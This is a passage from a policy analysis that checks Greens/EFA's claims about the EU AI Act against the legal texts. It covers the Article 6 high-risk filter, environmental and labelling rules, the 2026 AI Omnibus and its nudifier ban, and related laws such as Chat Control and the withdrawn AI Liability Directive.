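The negotiators also cut the six-week consultation, the environmental check and the explicit duty not to use a system without a plan to reduce the harm. Organisations must still describe the people affected, the risks, the human oversight and what they will do if something goes wrong, and send the results to the authority. Public authorities must also put a summary in the EU database, where anyone can read it unless the system is used for policing, migration or border control.

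Lagodinsky counted mandatory assessments "for certain AI deployers" among the group's improvements to the Commission's proposal. This is accurate. The Commission had proposed no such assessment, and the final duty applies only to some deployers, though it covers many of the public decisions in which people cannot go to another provider.

### Complaints and explanations

Van Sparrentak said the Act would ensure that people in Europe "never again stand empty handed against a computer", as they had in the Dutch child benefits scandal. The Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded that they repay childcare benefits, which pushed many into debt. The authority used a model that scored applications for risk and treated non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor. Parents often could not learn why the authority had singled them out.

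Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, an authority that wants to introduce such a model will have to assess its effects on people's rights and register its use. The Act also lets parents complain to a supervisory authority and ask the benefits office to explain a decision that seriously affects them. The Commission's proposal included neither option.

Both are weaker than what Parliament adopted. In Parliament's version, the supervisory authority had to tell people the progress and outcome of their complaint, and they could go to court if they heard nothing for three months. The final Act only requires the authority to take complaints into account in its work. It is more generous about who can complain, since it lets any person or organisation do so. In Social Europe's *European Parliament on AI Act* (2023), Sarah Chander and Ella Jakubowska of EDRi reported that Parliament had rejected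 a right for public-interest organisations to complain.

Chander and Jakubowska wrote that Parliament also rejected a right to an explanation for all AI systems and limited it to high-risk ones. Parliament wanted the explanation to cover the role of the AI system, the main parameters of the decision and the input data, but the negotiators narrowed this to the role of the system and the main elements of the decision in the final Act. For the Dutch parents, the input data could have been the most revealing part because it included their nationality. The GDPR does, however, let people ask for the personal data an authority holds on them.

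"Never again" overstates what the AI Act can prevent. The right to an explanation covers decisions made on the basis of an AI system's output. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the model selected applications and officials then decided on them, so an authority could dispute whether the right applies. Under the Act's transition rules, public authorities have until August 2030 to make systems they already use comply. Part of the damage also came from officials who demanded full repayment over small errors, which no rule on AI would have prevented.

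### The Article 6 filter

All these protections depend on whether a system counts as high-risk. Under the Commission's proposal, every system with a use on the list was high-risk, but Article 6 of the final Act lets providers exempt a system they consider harmless.

Consider a program that ranks job applicants. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview includes CV-sorting software among its examples of high-risk AI. To use the filter, the provider has to show that the program poses no significant risk because it does one of four things:

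- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It looks for patterns in earlier human decisions without replacing them.
- It prepares for an assessment that a person will make.

The provider might rely on the last of these, arguing that the ranking is only preparation because a recruiter reads the applications and makes every decision.

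This argument should fail, because a system that profiles people always counts as high-risk. Profiling, a term from the GDPR, means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their performance at work. Ranking applicants by suitability is therefore profiling. The provider could probably exempt a simpler program that copies qualifications from CVs into a table or removes duplicate applications. A search tool that shows recruiters only the CVs containing certain words is a harder case, because it doesn't score applicants but can still determine whose applications recruiters read.

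Rights organisations campaigned against the filter during the trilogues because it lets providers judge their own products, and they save money if they find no risk. The filter also conflicted with the group's early demands. In 2021, Van Sparrentak had asked for certification of every high-risk application, and an amendment by Lagodinsky, listed on Parltrack, would have required classification both before a system went on sale and during its life.

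But Parliament's text, which the group supported, already contained a filter. It required a provider to send the authorities its reasons for using the filter, and they had three months to object. A provider that misclassified a system and sold it within those three months faced a fine. Under the final Act, the provider only has to write down its assessment, show it to the authorities on request and register the system in the EU database. The AI Omnibus kept the registration duty but shortened it. Authorities can still reclassify a system later and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. The final Act is stricter for a program that ranks applicants, however, because Parliament's text had no rule on profiling.

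There is a good case for some filter, because "recruitment" includes software that tidies the layout of CVs as well as software that rejects applicants, and the full set of duties makes little sense for the former. Parliament's version would also have required national authorities to review a potentially large number of notifications about harmless products. The weakness of the final version is that authorities may not look at a wrongly exempted system until it is already in use.

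### Energy and the environment

The Commission had left the environmental impact of AI to voluntary codes of conduct. Lagodinsky's amendments called for risk assessments to consider the environment in every sector, and Parliament adopted several environmental rules in June 2023. Article 4a made environmental well-being a general principle for all AI, but specified that applying the principles to ordinary systems would not create new obligations. Article 12 required high-risk systems to be able to record their energy consumption. Article 28b required providers of foundation models to make it possible to measure consumption and to follow standards for using less energy once those standards existed.

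The trilogues removed most of this, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The EU AI Act and environmental protection*. The foundation is close to the German Greens, but its account matches the legal texts. The Commission must ask standards bodies to develop standards on energy and resource use, but companies do not have to follow them. Codes of conduct on environmental impact are again voluntary. The strongest remaining rule requires providers of general-purpose models to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption.

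Ebert, Alder and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI, Climate, and Regulation* that this rule has large gaps. It covers the energy used to develop a model but not the energy used to answer queries. For the BLOOM family of language models, they cite an estimate that 200 to 500 million queries use as much energy as training. A service with 100 million queries a day would reach that point in two to five days. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk, and there is no equivalent rule for water. Providers of high-risk systems document the computing resources they used but not the energy.

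Van Sparrentak had said that the largest models would have to be more transparent about their energy use. Ebert and colleagues point out that only authorities receive the figures, so the public may learn nothing. Lagodinsky's claim that the group had helped introduce "environmental obligations" is correct in a narrow sense, but none of these obligations limits energy use. Warso and Shrishak (2024) summed up the Act's approach to the environment in the title of their paper, *Hope*. Ebert and colleagues are somewhat more optimistic. They argue that the Act's risk assessments should cover environmental harm, because its opening article names environmental protection alongside fundamental rights. If regulators accepted that reading, providers of high-risk systems and the largest models would have to assess environmental harm as well as keep records.

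### Labels for AI-generated content

The rules on labelling changed less during the negotiations. The Commission had already proposed that people who publish deepfakes must disclose them. The final Act also requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in a form that software can detect, and publishers to label AI-generated text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The marking duty has applied to new systems since August 2026, and the AI Omnibus gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply.

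Van Sparrentak said the Act would protect people against "AI-generated disinformation". Labels help people recognise synthetic content from companies that follow the rules, but they do little against people who deceive others by removing the labels or using tools that don't add them.

### Lobbying and the argument about costs

Van Sparrentak also said that the group had "fought an unprecedented Big Tech lobby", especially over the largest models. The press release gives no evidence for this, but other sources give some. Agence Europe described a letter to the negotiators from six industry organisations on 27 November 2023, the day the talks on foundation models stalled. One of them, CCIA, represents companies such as Google, Amazon and Meta. The organisations complained of unclear definitions, asked for "co-regulation" of foundation models and objected to extra requirements on the use of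 copyrighted training data. A year earlier, OpenAI had argued in a paper for EU officials that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system.

France, Germany and Italy later made an argument similar to OpenAI's, that the law should regulate applications rather than the underlying technology. Amnesty International's Agnès Callamard warned the three governments against giving in to the industry's claims. But the similarity does not prove that American companies persuaded them, because France and Germany had their own young AI companies to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The evidence shows that large technology companies pressed for lighter rules, but not that their lobbying was unprecedented.

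*The missed opportunity of the EU AI Act*, a 2023 guest article in Tech.eu, complained that Europe had focused on the risks of AI and neglected its rewards. Italy, France and Germany warned that unnecessary administrative burdens would hinder Europe's ability to innovate. In 2021 the Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth €170,000, or around 4%. A large company can easily absorb that, but a start-up with few customers may struggle, especially while the standards meant to explain the requirements are unfinished.

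For foundation models, however, the argument about costs also supports regulation. A small European company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model has to meet the high-risk requirements itself, and to do so it needs information about the model that only the developer has. In November 2023, Parliament's negotiators gave this as a reason for binding rules. A code of conduct without sanctions would have saved the developers money, but it could have made compliance harder for the smaller companies that depend on them.

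## The reopening of the Act and other AI laws since 2024

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the AI Act, before the high-risk rules had started to apply. The proposal became the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. Greens/EFA opposed the reopening, used it to push for a ban on "nudifier" apps, and then mostly voted for the result. That vote put the group at odds with digital rights organisations that had campaigned alongside it against facial recognition.

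### What the Commission wanted to change

The rules for uses such as hiring and policing were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. But the standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and some countries had not set up the authorities to enforce the rules. The Commission wanted to delay the rules until standards or other guidance were ready, but no later than a final deadline. It also proposed changes that had little to do with the late standards, such as no longer requiring providers to register systems they exempt through the Article 6 filter.

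| Provision | AI Act, 2024 | Commission, November 2025 | AI Omnibus, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of duties for listed high-risk uses | 2 August 2026 | When standards are ready, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| Start of duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | When standards are ready, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems exempted through the Article 6 filter | Registration | No registration | Shorter registration |
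| Staff training in AI | Companies must ensure sufficient knowledge | Governments encourage it | Companies must support it, with no set level |
| AI in machinery | AI Act applies directly | No change | Machinery law applies instead |
| Nudifier apps | No specific ban | No specific ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |

Greens/EFA's *AI ‘nudifier ban’ will protect women and children in EU* (2026) called the proposal an attempt at deregulation "under the pretext of cutting red tape". Van Sparrentak again negotiated for the group in IMCO. Markéta Gregorová, the group's only remaining Pirate, took over in LIBE, two years after voting against the AI Act. Lagodinsky worked on the opinion of the legal affairs committee, which could advise the two lead committees but not decide the text.

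Arba Kokalari of the EPP led Parliament's work with Michael McNamara, an Irish member of Renew. Kokalari argued that companies needed fixed dates and had to know whether their products were high-risk. In the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*, she said Europe should "not punish companies who introduce innovative AI features in safe products". Her case was strongest on duplication, since a manufacturer that already has to prove a machine safe under one law may gain little from proving it again under another. But product safety law mainly deals with physical harm, and a physically safe machine can still monitor the people who work with it or discriminate against them.

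### From the committee vote to the deal

IMCO and LIBE adopted their position on 18 March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. They replaced the Commission's flexible start with fixed dates and added the nudifier ban. They also wanted lighter AI Act duties for products covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and radio equipment. The plenary adopted Parliament's position on 26 March. Van Sparrentak called the ban a "huge win" but objected to the product exemptions, which she blamed on the German Christian Democrats. "Instead of one standard for high risk AI, EPP now wants twelve", she said.

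The talks collapsed over these exemptions on 29 April, after twelve hours. According to Greens/EFA's *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right* (2026), the EPP and Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen halted the talks with far-right support, on orders from German Chancellor Friedrich Merz and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. Van Sparrentak called it a "German EPP coup".

EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper with eight other organisations, confirms part of this account by describing intense pressure from industry and the German government. But Greens/EFA did not mention that the EPP was defending a position Parliament had voted for, which favoured lighter duties for regulated products. Gregorová also blamed part of Renew, which makes the dispute look less like a plot between the EPP and the far right.

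The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. Its main concession to industry was to move machinery from the first to the second of the AI Act's two groups of EU product safety laws. Manufacturers of products in the first group must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. Most of the Act does not apply to products in the second group, but lawmakers are supposed to write similar requirements into the product laws.

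A manufacturer of factory robots that use AI to stop when a worker comes too close will follow only the machinery law. But the Commission must add AI requirements to that law in time for them to apply by 2 August 2028. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), requires a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. EDRi and its partners doubted that machinery rules would cover bias or the monitoring of workers.

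Greens/EFA's *AI trilogue* (2026) conceded the change on machinery but said that negotiators had "thwarted" further attempts to deregulate. The negotiators did keep toys and medical devices under the AI Act. However, the law requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where it can limit the Act's duties for such products because their own safety laws protect people equally well. The argument over exemptions will therefore continue, and the Commission will make the first decision.

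### How the nudifier ban works

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The ban covers nudifiers, which turn ordinary photos of people into fake nudes, and also systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

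A provider breaks the ban if it offers a system intended for such images. It also breaks the ban if it offers a general image generator that users can predictably and repeatedly use to make them, and the generator lacks reasonable safeguards such as filters and a way to deal with reported misuse. An organisation that uses AI breaks the ban only if it sets out to make the forbidden material. Editing an existing nude image is allowed if the result is no more explicit.

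The Act does not cover people who use AI for purely personal purposes. If a pupil makes a fake nude of a classmate, the ban can apply to the company behind the app, but the pupil's liability depends on other laws, including criminal law.

### Who got the ban into the law

In its statement on the committee vote, Greens/EFA (2026), the group credited the ban to its own initiative, and it later credited a Greens/EFA amendment. But the Spanish government says in La Moncloa's *The European Union agrees to Spain's proposal to ban sexual deepfakes* (2026) that it proposed the ban in January, with later support from France, after Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had produced nude images of women and minors. McNamara has also claimed credit, saying in Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*, "I made sure this issue was brought into the AI Act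 Omnibus".

These claims can all be partly true, because Parliament and the Council each needed their own proposal. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council introduced the ban first, in its March 2026 mandate, while Parliament added an equivalent one at the same time. The Council's version also covered child sexual abuse material, while Parliament's focused on intimate images made without consent. Greens/EFA can fairly claim to have pushed for the ban in Parliament, but not to have started it in the EU.

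The Grok scandal probably mattered more than any single amendment. Digital Watch's *EU lawmakers push limits on AI nudity apps* reported that more than 50 MEPs responded to the scandal by asking the Commission whether existing law prohibited such apps. McNamara told Euronews that people saw a gap in the law and took the Omnibus as an opportunity to fill it.

### The first days of enforcement

Van Sparrentak had said in May that by the end of the year everyone would be safe from nudifier apps "being widely available on the EU market". A week before the ban took effect, she and Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green, sent the Commission a letter from 81 MEPs in four groups, asking it to enforce the ban actively instead of waiting for complaints. According to the Austrian Green party, Grüne (2026), Austria had still not named an authority to enforce the ban, 15 months after the deadline.

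NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that research commissioned by Green MEPs found nine of the ten most popular nudifier sites still online on 2 December. The other, under Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline. The ten sites had drawn more than six million visits from the EU in October. Schilling compared a ban that nobody enforces to a speed limit without speed cameras.

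The Austrian party said in Grüne (2026) that none of the tested sites had effective safeguards. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, wrote more cautiously that nobody could verify the safeguards. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep nudifiers from spreading. One day is too short to test the ban, but the results show how much it depends on authorities that some countries have not yet appointed.

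### A "Green win" or a rollback

Parliament approved the AI Omnibus on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. In Greens/EFA, 35 members voted for it, two voted against and nine abstained, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. In The Left, 31 of the 41 members who voted opposed it. Most abstentions came from groups on the right, and the European Conservatives and Reformists said the law did not simplify enough.

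Van Sparrentak said in Greens/EFA's *Nudifier ban* (2026) that the group had turned an attempt to weaken the rules "into a Green win". In the debate the day before, however, Greens/EFA and The Left said that the EU had "yielded to blackmail" and had no need to reopen the Act, according to Pisonero Hernández's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

EDRi, Amnesty International, Access Now and six other organisations had asked MEPs to reject the whole law "rather than presenting limited damage control as victories". They agreed that nudifiers do severe harm, but pointed out that the AI Act already had a procedure for reviewing its list of bans. The critics warned in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* that "a headline ban should not distract from the wider reality" of delayed and weaker safeguards.

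The two sides judged the law against different baselines. The negotiators had improved on the Commission's proposal by keeping the registration duty and adding the ban, but in almost every other area people lost protection they had under the AI Act of 2024. For example, providers no longer have to state in the registration entry why they exempted their system or in which countries it is on sale.

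Van Sparrentak's claim that the group had kept deregulation "to a minimum" is hard to defend on the delay, the main purpose of the proposal. The final dates are the latest the Commission had asked for. A company that sells the first unit of a system before the deadline can also keep selling the same model after it without meeting the high-risk duties, until it significantly changes the design. EDRi and its partners warned that this rewards companies for rushing systems to market.

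Rejecting the law would also have caused problems. The duties for listed uses would have started on 2 August 2026 without finished standards, and the nudifier ban would have been lost with the rest of the law. The critics thought that guidance and better-resourced authorities could have made up for the missing standards. The law would have passed even if all 46 of Greens/EFA's voting members had opposed it, so the group was deciding only whether to endorse a compromise it had helped negotiate, much as in 2024.

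### The AI Liability Directive

The AI Act lets authorities fine companies but does not give victims compensation. The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make it easier for victims to sue. They usually have to prove that someone was at fault and that the fault caused the harm, which is difficult when the evidence is inside a company's software. Under the directive, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a victim showed that a company had broken a relevant duty, a court could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach led to the AI's harmful output. The company could have rebutted this presumption.

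The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. Lagodinsky objected, as did the EPP's Axel Voss, who led Parliament's work on it. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, fill part of the gap. They cover software and do not require proof of fault, but they compensate people only for injury, damaged property and lost data. Someone rejected by a biased hiring program cannot use them, though the directive could have helped in such a case.

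### Chat Control

"Chat Control" is the critics' name for EU rules on scanning private messages for child sexual abuse material. Since 2021, a temporary exception to EU privacy law has let companies such as Meta and Microsoft scan messages voluntarily. Software compares images with digital fingerprints of known abuse material and can also look for new material or for text that suggests an adult is grooming a child. Greens/EFA opposes this because it searches the messages of people who are not suspected of a crime.

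Parliament rejected an extension in March 2026, and the exception expired in April. The member states sent the text back, and on 7 July Parliament voted 331 to 304 to handle it urgently, according to Greens/EFA's *ChatControl* (2026). At this stage, opponents needed a majority of all members, about 360 votes, to reject it. EDRi's *The “Chat Control 1.0” saga* (2026) reported that they won the vote by only 314 to 276, so the exception returned and now runs until April 2028.

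Greens/EFA's *ChatControl return* (2026), published on 9 July, the day of that vote, called the procedure an "undemocratic manoeuvre". It said that most MEPs had voted against the scheme, though they were a majority only of those who voted, not of all MEPs. The group won an amendment that protects end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. Gregorová called the outcome a "bittersweet victory". According to Patrick Breyer, the main dispute in the talks on a permanent law is whether companies may scan everyone's messages or only those of suspects.

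### Algorithmic management

On 17 December 2025, Parliament voted by 451 to 45, with 153 abstentions, to ask the Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management, which is the use of software to assign shifts, monitor staff or rate their performance. Parliament wanted employers to tell workers about such software and to leave decisions on hiring, dismissal and pay to a human. It also wanted to stop employers from processing data about workers' emotions, private conversations or location outside working hours. The AI Act already regulates some of these practices. A separate law could go further towards the limits on workplace surveillance that van Sparrentak demanded in 2021, but the Commission does not have to propose one.

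### Military AI

The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes, so Greens/EFA has pursued limits on autonomous weapons through resolutions and the EU budget. In *European Defence Fund boost for the defence industry with no Parliamentary scrutiny* (2019), the group says it initiated Parliament's September 2018 call for a ban on such weapons. It also took credit for barring them from the European Defence Fund, though it criticised the fund itself in *Deal on EU fund a worrying gift to defence industry* (2019).

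The group was friendlier to AGILE, a €115 million programme that helps smaller companies develop defence technology, including AI and drones. In a press release of 6 October 2026, it said AGILE would boost EU sovereignty without funding lethal autonomous weapons. The member states had already excluded certain lethal autonomous systems in their negotiating mandate in June, according to Agence Europe's *EU member states adopt EU Council mandate to negotiate with European Parliament*. These exclusions apply only to EU funding, so governments can still develop such weapons with their own money.
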